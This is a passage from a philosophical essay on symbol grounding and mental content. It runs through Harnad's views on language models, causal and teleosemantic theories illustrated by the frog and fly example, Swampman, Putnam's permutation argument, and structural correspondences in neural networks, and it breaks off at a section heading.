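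Color words may not tell us much about other words. In *Language and the game of life*, a commentary on the color experiments of Steels and Tony Belpaeme, Harnad writes that the simulations contain the right components but combine them wrongly. He thinks language evolved because it lets people acquire new categories by instruction, as a child does who hears about zebras before seeing one, and not so that two individuals looking at the same objects could tell each other which one they had in mind. Steels (2012) was more cautious in the abstract of a talk, *Tackling the symbol grounding problem*, than in his 2008 title, and said that some aspects of the problem were solved and others were not.

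### Abstract words and words for colors

Steels limited his claim to words that a perceptual test could apply to, which left out "serendipity" and "holy water". Harnad sees no special problem in abstract words. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* (2025), a blog post recording his conversation with the language model DeepSeek, he points out that every dictionary defines "justice", so it can be reached through definitions from any minimal grounding set. He adds that all categories are abstract to some degree, since even recognizing purple means attending to some features of a thing and ignoring the rest.

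This shows that an abstract word does not need its own feature detector. It is less clear that a chain of definitions gives the word enough meaning. A child who has learned "zebra" from a definition can check her understanding at a zoo. But two adults who know the same definition of "justice" may disagree about whether a tax is just, and looking at the tax will not show which of them is applying the word correctly. Harnad replies to such worries that all categories outside logic and mathematics are approximate, whether people learn them by perception or by definition. That is plausible for "cat", because people can compare their approximate category with actual cats, but it leaves open what they should compare their category of justice with.

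Color words raise the opposite difficulty, because they have an obvious perceptual basis that some people lack. An anonymous correspondent suggested to Harnad that language models are like people born blind, who know a great deal about color from what sighted people tell them. In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad accepts that blind people have this knowledge but rejects the comparison. Blind people understand what others tell them because they have already grounded enough other words in their own experience, and a model trained only on text has no such experience. He thinks Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from very early in life, had also grounded enough words this way.

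The example shows that no single sense is necessary, but not that a learner could manage with no senses at all. Harnad agrees that people need not all start from the same words. Text carries some perceptual information, since researchers have recovered people's ratings of hot and cold from word vectors. Harnad can accept this, because he grants that a language model may describe things better than any textbook but denies that describing a thing amounts to knowing what the word for it refers to. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues likewise write that language can express anything except new sensations, so someone who wants to know what an acetic smell is has to smell it.

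### Language models and robots that act

Harnad now thinks language models are ungrounded tools, much like dictionaries, for users whose own words are grounded. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, he attributes many of the models' remarkable abilities to biases that appear in language at a very large scale. He tells DeepSeek that it has all the words but does not know what they refer to unless it is a robot at the level of T3.

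Harnad also rejects Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim that some of these models have referential grounding. He thinks connecting a word to its referents requires the ability to recognize and handle them, which a model without sensors or limbs lacks. But the two sides are partly answering different questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask only whether a model's states have content, while Harnad asks whether the words mean anything *to* the model. He also remarks that he doesn't really know what "intrinsic meaning" means, although he used the phrase himself in 1990. His objection is more convincing as an argument about understanding than about content.

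Harnad allows that a language model that was also an autonomous robot might succeed, if it learned to recognize and handle the things named by the words in a minimal grounding set and came close to human ability. Robot makers are now building systems that come somewhat closer to this. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to "vision-language-action" models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence. These models are trained on language, images, movements, readings of the robot's own bodily state and descriptions of tasks.

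In an older design, a language model translated instructions into commands for a separate controller, and the robot's movements did not shape the model's internal states. In newer systems, training links what the robot perceives and does to whether it succeeds, so an internal state that responds to cups may persist because it helps the robot grasp them. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding, but they regard robots trained this way as among the most interesting cases.

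A robot that can find apples and pick them up meets Harnad's criterion for directly grounding the single word "apple", but he would probably be unimpressed. In his exchange with DeepSeek, he dismisses "hybrid" as a weasel word. He insists that grounding has to be built from the bottom up, starting with categories learned through action, and says that anything else amounts to a toddler robot with a dictionary.

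The order matters for a human learner, because a definition is useless to someone who understands none of the words in it. It may matter less for a network, which can learn from a definition without understanding it. Later training could tie the patterns it has picked up from text to camera images and movements. But a robot's skill at handling apples helps ground its word for them only if the robot uses the same internal states when it talks about apples and when it reaches for one.

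## What makes a state about one thing and not another

An internal state that guides a robot's hand to an apple could be about apples, round red objects, or the patch of light that an apple casts on the camera. All three are present whenever the robot reaches successfully, so contact with the world does not settle which one the state is about. Philosophers have proposed several theories to answer this question, and they often test them on the example of a frog that snaps at flies.

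A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond that is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a black pellet that an experimenter rolls past. A pattern of activity in the frog's brain, R, triggers the snap. If R means "fly", the frog misrepresents the pellet, but if R means "small, dark, moving thing", the frog represents it correctly, even though the pellet is inedible. This section covers attempts to settle which meaning is right by looking at what causes R or what R is for. The next section covers theories based on R's relations to other representations.

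### Causes

A photograph of Judy resembles her identical twin, Trudy, just as much. The philosopher Dennis Stampe used such cases in 1977 to argue that resemblance cannot determine whom a picture shows. The photograph shows Judy because she stood in front of the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* surveys theories that apply the same causal idea to thoughts.

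On the simplest version, the crude theory from Martínez's red wall example, a state represents whatever causes it. Flies and pellets both cause the frog's state R, so R means "fly or pellet" and the frog is never wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because every apparent mistake adds another "or" to the content. *Covariance II*, a discussion of Fodor's work, also lists the reverse problem, that some of the things a state is about do not cause it. For example, a motionless fly does not cause R, even if R is about flies.

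The distance problem arises because the fly causes R through a series of steps. The fly reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image sets off the nerve signals that produce R. All of these cause R, so a causal theory has to explain why R is about the fly and not about the light or the image.

More exact measures of correlation do not solve both problems easily. Suppose R means whatever R makes most probable. Every case with a fly is also a case with a fly or a pellet, so P(fly or pellet | R) can never be lower than P(fly | R), and the rule never favors "fly" over "fly or pellet". Suppose instead that R means whatever makes R most probable. This rule could exclude pellets if frogs respond to them a little less reliably than to flies. But flies cause R only through the retinal image, so R is at least as probable given the image as given the fly, and the rule favors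 the image. Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* calls solving both problems together "the hard problem" for theories that use only causal probabilities.

Stampe suggested that only the causes that operate under normal conditions determine what a state is about. For the frog's internal state R, these might be the conditions in a pond without experimenters, where hardly anything but flies triggers R. However, retinal images also trigger R in ponds, so the theory still doesn't settle whether R is about flies or retinal images. It also needs to explain what makes the pond normal without assuming that R is supposed to detect flies.

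Fodor's own solution compares the causes with one another. On his theory of asymmetric dependence, a state means "dog" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because dogs do, and dogs would cause it even if the other things did not.
3. This dependence holds at a single time and does not consist in one connection having come before the other.

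Someone who sees a fox in poor light may think it is a dog. Foxes cause dog thoughts only because dogs do and foxes look like dogs. If dogs stopped causing these thoughts, foxes would stop causing them too, but dogs would still cause them if foxes didn't. So the thought is about dogs, and applying it to a fox is a mistake. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, but their salivation did not mean "food".

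The theory gives a less welcome result for the frog. Flies and pellets look alike to it, so a change that made it ignore one would probably make it ignore the other, and neither one's connection to R is more basic. Both connections seem to depend on the one between R and small, dark, moving things. If flies became large and white, they would no longer trigger R, but small, dark, moving things still would. This suggests that R means "small, dark, moving thing". By the same reasoning, if something changed how these things affect the retina, they would stop triggering R, but the old retinal image would still trigger it. So the theory seems to imply that R is about the image.

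People can recognize a dog by many different sights and sounds, so no single image is the basic cause of their dog thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there may therefore be no connection on which all the others depend. An electrode in the brain could also produce a dog thought whether or not dogs could, which violates the second condition. It is also hard to see why foxes would affect the brain only because dogs do, unless the state already means "dog". The theory cannot rely on that meaning, because it was supposed to explain it.

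### Functions and natural selection

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but hearts exist because pumping helped ancestral animals survive. On the theory of functions that most supporters of teleosemantics accept, pumping is therefore the heart's function and thumping is a side effect. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has this function but fails to perform it. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes theories that explain misrepresentation as a failure of this general kind. Natural selection involves no intentions or interpretation, so content that depends on it would be intrinsic meaning in Harnad's sense.

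Fred Dretske, one of the first philosophers to develop such a theory, started from indication. A state R in a frog's brain indicates a fly if, in the local circumstances, the probability of a fly given R is 1. Similarly, a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor as long as only visitors ring it. If doorbells were made of nuts and squirrels began ringing them, the sound would no longer indicate a visitor. Indication alone can't explain misrepresentation, because a state can't indicate something that isn't there. But a state can fail to perform its function, so Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. R gets this function when evolution or learning recruits it to control the frog's tongue because of what it indicates, and it misrepresents when it later occurs without that thing.

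Dretske saw that it may be unclear what a state has the function of indicating. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down into the low-oxygen sediment where they live. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria follow it upward and die. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do perfectly. The same question arises for a state that helped frogs find flies by responding to small dark things, since its function could be to indicate flies or just small dark things.

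In 1986 Dretske argued that a creature has definite contents only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. If a creature could learn to find flies by sound and smell as well as sight, no fixed list of sensations would capture what its state had the function of indicating. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list is eventually complete. The requirement also seems to rule out misrepresentation by innate senses, and Dretske later dropped it as a condition for having content.

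Ruth Millikan looks instead at the mechanism that uses a representation, which she calls its consumer. R's consumer is the frog's system for catching prey. On her theory, R means whatever had to be true on the past occasions when R helped this system contribute to the survival of frogs. On those occasions there had to be food where the tongue struck, so R means "frog food there", and the frog misrepresents the pellet.

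R does not have to be a reliable sign of something to be about it. Beavers slap the water with their tails at signs of danger, and other beavers dive for cover. The slap means danger even if there are many false alarms, because diving was worthwhile when the danger was real. Millikan's theory also seems to explain why a frog's internal state is about the fly and not the image on its retina, since the fly is what feeds the frog. But the frog could not have caught the fly without the image, so it is not obvious that her theory rules out the image.

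Millikan's method may also give contents that are too specific. Infected flies did not help the frog, and neither did flies it caught while a crow stood nearby. If content includes everything that success required, the frog's state R means "uninfected food with no crow around". Paul Pietroski describes imaginary creatures called kimu, some of which have a mutation that gives them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf in this direction. Pietroski thinks the state is just about red, since a present-day kimu may never have seen a snorf and would run toward a red flag in a crowd of them.

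Millikan accepts the consequence. She points out that if a tortoise's states could only be about the properties that cause them, it could not represent food as food, because nobody can see that something is nutritious. This is a good reason to allow that states can be about more than appearances, but it does not make the result about the kimu much more believable.

Karen Neander looks at the mechanism that produces R. Evolution could favor the frog's visual system for responding to something only if it did respond to that thing, and frogs' eyes don't respond to nutrients. Neander concludes that R means roughly "small, dark, moving thing", so the frog makes no mistake about the pellet. But a frog with damage to the thalamus, a brain region, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs, and its state is then wrong even on Neander's account.

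She also has a more detailed answer to the distance problem. The visual system responds to the object by responding to the image, not the other way around. Evolution favored the response to the image because it let the system respond to the object, so R is about the object.

### Whether evolution can settle what the frog sees

Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog's internal state is about flies or about small dark moving things. If the two always coincide in the frog's pond, snapping at one is as useful as snapping at the other. The standard reply is that selection depends on what causes survival, not on what happens to coincide with that cause. The heart's pumping and thumping always occurred together, but hearts were selected for pumping because only pumping kept animals alive.

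That reply works for the heart because thumping did nothing useful. Neander herself pointed out that it does not settle the case of the frog, because the fly's look and its nutrients both contributed to survival. In her example, a gene changed the shape of an antelope's hemoglobin. The antelope took up more oxygen, so it could move to higher ground, where it found richer pasture and became healthier. Evolution favored the gene for all of these effects. A trait's history therefore leaves several candidate functions, and Millikan and Neander have different rules for choosing among them.

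Their disagreement is partly about what we are trying to explain when we say what a state is about. Saying that the frog's state is about food helps explain why snapping was good for frogs. Saying that it is about a small, dark, moving thing is more helpful for explaining how the visual system works, and it fits mainstream theories of vision, on which the brain represents an object's visible features before it represents anything invisible. Neander's answer therefore seems better as an account of what the frog sees. Dennett and the philosopher David Papineau think it is not a problem if a frog's state has no single exact content. That is plausible for frogs, but a person can wonder whether a small dark thing is a fly, and a theory of human thought would be inadequate if it could not distinguish thinking that something is small and dark from thinking that it is a fly.

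Human thoughts also concern things that never gave anyone's ancestors an advantage. Tomorrow has not caused anything yet, and quarks are everywhere, so no animal could have gained by detecting where they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such concepts as the most serious objection to teleosemantics, though no other naturalistic theory has explained them clearly either. Some philosophers apply teleosemantics only to simple perceptual states and hope to build the rest from these. Millikan holds that mechanisms pass functions on to new products. An octopus has a mechanism for camouflage, so the pattern it produces on an unfamiliar seabed has the function of matching that seabed, even though no octopus has produced that pattern before. Similarly, a mechanism for learning to recognize faces can produce a state with the function of recognizing one particular face.

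### Functions from learning

The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives learning a larger role in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that Shea allows functions to come from learning and design as well as from evolution. He requires that some process stabilize successful behavior and that internal states reliably help to guide it. An animal might, unlike the frog in the example, have to learn what to snap at. If a keeper raises it on nourishing black pellets, its successes with pellets will strengthen the response. Its internal state could then be about pellets, even if its ancestors lived on flies.

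Fodor objected to earlier theories of this kind. Suppose a teacher trains a pupil to produce a certain state when she sees dogs, and no fox appears during the training. If she sees a fox the next day and the state occurs, Dretske would call this a mistake. But a fox would also have caused the state during training if one had appeared, so one could equally claim that she learned "dog or fox". The teacher meant her to learn "dog", but a theory that appeals to the teacher's intention relies on a content it has not explained.

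Shea's emphasis on feedback partly answers this, because feedback can exclude things that never contributed to success. Foxes played no part in the successes that stabilized the pupil's response, whatever the teacher intended, so there is a reason to say the response is not about them. But feedback is less good at choosing between several properties of the things that did contribute. The pupil's successes fit "dog" and "animal that looks like this" equally well, and the look of dogs did play a part in them.

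### Swampman and Twin Earth

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of him, now known as Swampman. The copy walks to Davidson's house and talks to his friends, who notice nothing odd. But it has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so none of its parts have functions of the historical kind. According to teleosemantics, its states are therefore not about anything. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports that, in an informal survey of philosophers who favor naturalistic theories, Swampman was the most important factor keeping them from accepting teleosemantics.

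Dretske replied by imagining that a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a copy of his old Tercel, except that the part resembling its fuel gauge does not move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed that part to measure fuel, so it is a mistake to call it broken, as people want to do. Dretske thinks people are misled in the same way when they credit Swampman with thoughts. The reply is reasonable for gauges and hearts but harder to accept for minds, because many philosophers believe that conscious experience depends only on the present state of the body. If so, Swampman has experiences, and when he has an experience of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, which already looks like a state with content. Dretske avoids this conclusion by denying that Swampman is conscious, which many people will find harder to believe than the claim that Swampman has no thoughts.

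Shea's theory makes the problem less severe. He accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they can acquire it once Swampman interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback.

Another reply relies on a thought experiment that Hilary Putnam published in 1975. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is an imaginary compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. An Earthman and his double on Twin Earth have the same thoughts running through their heads and both say "water", yet Putnam argued that the Earthman's word refers to H2O and his double's to XYZ, because each has been dealing with a different liquid. He concluded that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings.

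This view is called externalism about content. Tyler Burge extended it from the physical to the social environment. He imagined a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. The man's belief is false because arthritis is a disease of the joints. If he had grown up in a community that also used the word "arthritis" for pains in the thigh, his belief would have had a different content and could have been true, even if everything inside him were the same.

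Defenders of teleosemantics compare Swampman with XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth that looks and tastes like water but is not water, because water is H2O. They argue that Swampman's states may likewise look like thoughts from the outside and yet not be about anything, if having content consists in having the right history. Intuitions about an imaginary case cannot show that this is false, any more than the taste of XYZ could show that it is water. The comparison helps defend the theory but gives no positive reason to accept it. That reason has to come from how well the theory explains what the mental states of real animals and people are about. Twin Earth also supports only the claim that surroundings matter to reference, not the claim that evolutionary history does, and a causal theory could accommodate it too.

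Externalism suggests that a frog could keep its R while the content of R changed. Suppose frogs moved to a pond with no flies and survived for thousands of generations on small edible pellets that drifted by. On Millikan's theory, R would still mean "frog food", but different things would count as food. Unlike the change in content of the drinks machine's states in Panama, this change would not result from anyone's wishes.

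### Content as a useful description

Daniel Dennett doubted that there is a hidden fact about what R means. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes a strategy for predicting behavior. An observer treats a system as rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett held that any system whose behavior this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs in the full sense. An observer can predict the frog's behavior by supposing that it wants food and takes the pellet for food, or by supposing that it sees a small dark thing and is disposed to snap at such things. If both descriptions work equally well, then on Dennett's view there is no further fact about which is correct. Frances Egan holds a related view, that contents are posits theorists use and not properties of brain states themselves.

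These views explain the dispute between Millikan and Neander, whose descriptions of the frog serve different purposes. They also avoid the Swampman problem, because Davidson's friends could predict Swampman's behavior as easily as Davidson's.

The most serious objection is the regress described earlier, in which every interpreter needs another interpreter, because finding a description useful is itself a mental state with content. Dennett can answer that the patterns in behavior that make the strategy work are real, whether or not anyone notices them. But then the interpreter is not essential, and the patterns themselves need an explanation. For example, people can predict what a thermostat will do by supposing that it "believes" the room is cold, and this works because its metal strip bends with the temperature. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) makes a similar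 point about Egan. Even if contents are only posits, something must make one physical system suitable for such descriptions and another unsuitable. So Dennett may be right that some questions about the frog have no answer, but we still need to look at causes and functions.

### What to look for in a trained network

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) asks what determines the content of a vector in a neural network, and lists as candidates its relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other vectors. For example, a network might learn to find flies in photographs that people have labelled. A certain pattern in its activations might then occur both when a photograph shows a fly and when it shows a black pellet, even though no pellet appeared in training.

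A crude causal theory requires only that the pattern correlates with flies. This correlation is easy to establish, but it does not settle what the pattern represents, because the pattern also correlates with pellets and with arrangements of dark pixels. Landau and Keren apply this criticism to the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh and colleagues measured how similar a network's responses to each pair of inputs were, then compared these similarities across networks. They matched more closely in larger and better networks, even when some networks processed images and others text. The hypothesis is that these networks are converging on a model of one underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that such a match does not show what any of the patterns represent. Two networks could match perfectly and both respond to pellets as they do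 to flies. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 follow-up by Gröger and colleagues, who found that much of the reported match disappeared once they corrected for the chance similarities that larger networks produce.

To establish that a pattern of activations is about flies under Fodor's theory, researchers would have to show that everything else that triggers it does so only because flies do. But researchers can also trigger the pattern by writing its values directly into the network, which works whether or not flies trigger it. The electrode problem therefore arises for any network whose activations people can edit.

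The teleosemantic theories focus on training. For Dretske, the important evidence would be that training kept the pattern because it indicated flies and helped produce correct answers. Millikan's theory requires finding the later layers that use the pattern, then asking what had to be true of the photographs for this use to reduce the network's errors. Neander's requires identifying the visible features that training made the network respond to. Shea's requires tracing how feedback stabilized the pattern's role in the network's successes. Landau and Keren likewise want evidence about which parts of a network carry content, how these parts contribute to success and failure, and what they cause inside the network. They add that a state's content may make sense only relative to a particular task.

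Whether a response is an error can depend on the task attributed to the system. Baker and colleagues suppose that a region of the human brain that responds to faces responds in the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. If we consider only the information the response carries, it represents "face or outlet". If the region's task is to identify other people, the response misrepresents the outlet. Researchers have to infer a brain region's task, but they know exactly what they trained a network to do.

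This does not remove all the indeterminacy. Training rewarded the network in the example for matching labels, and people might also have labeled a photograph of a convincing plastic fly "fly". The pattern could therefore mean "fly" or "thing that people would label a fly", because both properties helped to explain the network's success, like the successive effects of the antelope's gene. The network also received only photographs, which makes the distance problem worse. A later section discusses whether predicting text can give a language model's states functions that extend beyond text.

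Wu's more basic objection is that teleosemantics cannot explain how a system first comes to represent anything. The theory explains which content a state has in a system that already uses its states to guide behavior. Wu grants that natural selection itself involves no representation, but argues that only a system that already represents things can use its states in the right way. An explanation of the system's earlier organization would face the same difficulty.

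The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests an answer with a case in which a mutation gives some rabbits neurons that fire in the presence of dogs and make the rabbits freeze. Dogs notice these rabbits less often, so they leave more offspring and the trait spreads. In the first such rabbit, neurons fire and muscles stop, and nothing has to represent a dog. After many generations of selection, the firing has a function. Wu anticipates this answer and objects that a physical description does not explain why the state counts as a representation. But a supporter of teleosemantics can answer that being a representation consists in having such a history, just as being water consists in being H2O. If the theory is otherwise sound, Wu's objection does not refute it as an account of simple contents.

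Wu, however, asks about a more demanding kind of state, one whose errors count as failures within the system's own organization and not only for an observer. A rabbit that freezes at a bush may never register its mistake, so its history alone does not explain how such a state could arise. A trained network is easier to study than a lineage of rabbits because it usually starts from random numbers, and researchers can save a copy at every stage of training. They can look for the point at which a pattern that only correlated with flies begins to affect the network's answers, and check whether the network ever uses the pattern to detect or correct its own mistakes.

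## Whether structure alone can fix meaning

The frog's state R also has relations to other states in the frog's brain, and some philosophers think that such relations determine what a state means. They think a state means "dog" because it leads to the thought of an animal, rules out the thought of a cat and makes the thinker expect barking. Text contains a lot of information about how words relate to one another, so if relations were enough, a language model could have states about dogs even if it had learned only from text.

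### Inferential role

According to inferential role semantics, a representation's content depends on the pattern of inferences and associations that connects it to other representations. For example, people who understand the word "and" infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", and they infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet". They don't also have to recognize an object that "and" refers to.

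Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, extend this idea to ordinary words. They point out that people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Even a word with plenty of referents may not get its meaning from them. Nobody has considered every possible postage stamp, but people would accept stamps made of clear glass or electronic tags inside envelopes, because they would still buy them to get letters delivered. So the concept of a stamp seems to depend on its links with payment, letters and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill also discuss the equation *f* = *ma*, which relates force, mass and acceleration without exactly defining any of them. People can use it without knowing much about what forces and masses ultimately are.

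Piantadosi and Hill argue that a language model acquires part of the role of "postage stamp" when it learns that people affix stamps to letters. Text is evidence about such roles because people's concepts produced it, just as the moon's movements are evidence about gravity. In their view, we can tell what a model's internal states mean only from how those states relate to one another, not from the model's training data or design. They don't claim that models capture human concepts perfectly, and they treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role.

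This is convincing for "and", and it explains why glass stamps would count as stamps. But Piantadosi and Hill also hold that someone with the right relationships between concepts can work out what a word refers to. A person can do this for "postage stamp" because she can already recognize letters and payments, much as the cryptologist could bring earlier knowledge to the dictionary. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inferential theories need some interaction with the world. People say "this is a cat" when they see one, and they act on what others tell them about cats. If seeing and acting are part of a word's role, its meaning does not depend only on relations between representations.

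### Matching words to things by distance

A structural correspondence is a match between relations among representations and relations among the things represented. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for adjacent places are strongly connected. Several models of how mammals plan routes suggest the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

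An example shows when a correspondence can settle which representation goes with which thing. Suppose a network has learned four words of an unknown language, and we know only the distances between their vectors and how much four objects differ from one another.

| Words | Distance | Objects | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| bim, dax | 6 | cat, dog | 2 |
| bim, fep | 4 | cat, horse | 4 |
| bim, wug | 3 | cat, truck | 8 |
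| dax, fep | 8 | dog, horse | 3 |
| dax, wug | 7 | dog, truck | 7 |
| fep, wug | 2 | horse, truck | 6 |

There are 24 ways to pair the words with the objects, and only one fits. "Fep" and "wug" are 2 apart, as are the cat and the dog, so those two words go with those two animals in some order. "Bim" and "fep" are 4 apart, as are the cat and the horse, so they match in the same way. "Fep" and the cat are in both matches, so they go together. Then "wug" goes with the dog, "bim" with the horse and "dax" with the truck, and the other distances agree.

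The same reasoning works for any table of three or more words in which no distance occurs twice. Each distance identifies one pair of words and one pair of objects. If two pairs of words share a word, that word must go with the object shared by the corresponding pairs of objects. So at most one matching can fit exactly.

Repeated distances can make the matching ambiguous. Suppose "fep" and "wug" are 2 apart, "bim" and "dax" are 2 apart, and every other pair is 6 apart. Suppose also that the objects are a cat, a dog, a truck and a bus, where the two animals are 2 apart, the two vehicles are 2 apart, and each animal is 6 from each vehicle. Eight matchings then fit equally well. "Fep" goes with an animal in four of them and with a vehicle in the other four.

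The electronic circuit discussed earlier has a symmetry of this kind, which is why its states fit both "and" and "or". A large vocabulary probably has fewer symmetries, so a single matching is more plausible there.

### Newman's objection

The first table had a unique solution only because someone had already decided which relation among the objects to measure. In 1927 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that people know the structure of the physical world but not its intrinsic nature. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge, because any set with enough members can be given any structure by choosing a suitable relation among them.

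To see why, suppose a drawer holds four coins, and we pair "fep" with the penny, "wug" with the nickel, "bim" with the dime and "dax" with the quarter. We then define the "drawer distance" between two coins as the distance between their words, so the penny and the nickel are 2 apart, the penny and the dime are 4 apart, and so on. The coins now have the same structure as the words, and we could do the same with four planets. In logic, a relation is just a list of which things go together, and every possible pattern has such a list. So if we claim only that *some* relation among the coins has the same structure as the words, we are claiming only that there are at least four coins. Russell conceded Newman's point in a letter.

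Someone can avoid the objection by naming a particular relation, such as how closely two animals resemble each other, and claiming that the network's distances match it. That claim could be false, so it is informative. But then something other than structure has to make the distances about that relation.

### Putnam's permutation argument

Putnam, who devised the Twin Earth case, later argued that even the complete set of true sentences in a language does not determine what its words refer to. A simple language could have three names, for a dog, a cat and a mouse, and two other words, "barks" and "chases". In a world that contains only these animals, the dog barks, the dog chases the cat, and the cat chases the mouse. We can reinterpret the language by replacing the dog with the cat, the cat with the mouse and the mouse with the dog, both in what the names refer to and in what "barks" and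 "chases" apply to. The same sentences are still true, although each name now refers to a different animal.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | the dog | the cat |
| "Tib" | the cat | the mouse |
| "Pip" | the mouse | the dog |
| "barks" | true of the dog | true of the cat |
| "chases" | holds from dog to cat and from cat to mouse | holds from cat to mouse and from mouse to dog |

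"Rex barks" is true on both interpretations. On the new one, "Rex" refers to the cat, and "barks" is true of the cat. "Rex chases Tib" is still true because "chases" now holds from the cat to the mouse. "Pip chases Rex" is still false because "chases" does not now hold from the dog to the cat.

Every sentence in the language keeps its truth value under the new interpretation, although no name keeps its referent. A word is true of an object on the usual interpretation exactly when it is true of that object's replacement on the new one. "Not" and "and" depend only on the truth of the sentences they apply to, and "everything" still covers the same three animals. The argument extends to any number of objects.

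The argument is also a serious problem for the claim that inferential role fixes reference. The new interpretation changes nothing inside the speaker, who still infers "something barks" from "Rex barks". So if only inferences among sentences fixed reference, nothing would make "Rex" refer to the dog rather than the cat. "Rex" could still have a definite referent, since something other than inferences and true sentences could determine it.

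### Natural relations and relations that do something

Most people will feel that the new interpretation is a cheat, because under it "chases" holds from the mouse to the dog. The philosopher David Lewis defended a version of this reaction in the 1980s, arguing that words refer, as far as possible, to natural properties and relations, which mark real similarities between things. Barking is more natural than the property of replacing something that barks. "Drawer distance" also fails this test, because it doesn't correspond to any real similarity between the coins.

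Putnam thought that adding a theory of reference would not help, because people could reinterpret the words of that theory too. If we add "words refer to natural properties", someone can give "natural" a new referent. Lewis answered that the properties have to *be* natural, whatever anyone's theory of reference says. Causal theorists can give a similar answer. A room's temperature bends a thermostat's strip however people interpret the word "cause". This seems to answer Putnam adequately, but it works because it brings in something besides structure.

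Requiring relations to be natural still leaves too many possible interpretations. A dolphin is closer to a shark in shape but closer to a cow in ancestry, and both relations are natural. The same distances between words could therefore match different animals, depending on whether they represent shape or ancestry. Postage stamps raise a different problem, because a paper stamp and an electronic tag have little in common apart from how people use them.

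Structures can match by accident even when the relations in them are perfectly natural. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Distance in space is as natural as any relation, but the frog's brain does not represent the asteroids, seemingly because they play no role in what the frog does.

### When a system uses a correspondence

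Williams argues that a structural correspondence can ground content only if the system exploits it. Exploiting it requires what Williams calls causal sensitivity and success relevance.

Causal sensitivity means that the relations among the internal states affect later processing. If neurons differed slightly in color and their colors happened to match something in the environment, the colors would still not represent anything, because no process in the brain responds to them. Distances between vectors in a language model could also fail to represent anything, if later processing does not respond to them.

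Williams finds some evidence that they are not, in an experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick on how models answer questions about capital cities. At certain layers, the models added a vector that changed the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while a model was processing "China", it produced "Beijing". The intervention failed in 37 percent of cases, but the results suggest that the models can use a consistent relation between the vectors for countries and those for capitals.

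Success relevance means that the system does better at its tasks the more closely its internal relations match the things they are supposed to represent. This excludes the asteroids. It also separates two explanations of the result about capitals. The model's vectors might match the actual relation between countries and capitals, or they might only match the similar statistics of the corresponding words. The facts and the word statistics differ in places, since people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Williams proposes changing a model's activations to fit either the facts or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves its performance more.

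What counts as better performance depends on training. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków but few people knew. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because that is what people would write. If people had also trained the model by rating the honesty of its answers, its task would partly be to tell the truth, and answering "Warsaw" would be a failure. Williams thinks both kinds of model could exploit correspondences with the real world, since knowing the facts is one way to predict what people write.

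Existing experiments do not establish that language models' internal states represent the world rather than word statistics. Williams discusses a 2023 study by Yida Chen and colleagues, who shifted models' activations away from the values that correspond to a city's true location. The models became worse at naming the city's country. But the researchers did not compare this with the effect of disrupting a match to word statistics. They also judged the models by whether their answers were true, although the models were trained only on prediction.

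This account explains why structure can matter to content without being enough to determine it. The correspondence explains how the rat finds its way, but the rat's history of reaching places determines which correspondence is relevant to content. Williams therefore uses the functions discussed in the previous section to answer Newman.

### Whether separately trained networks converge

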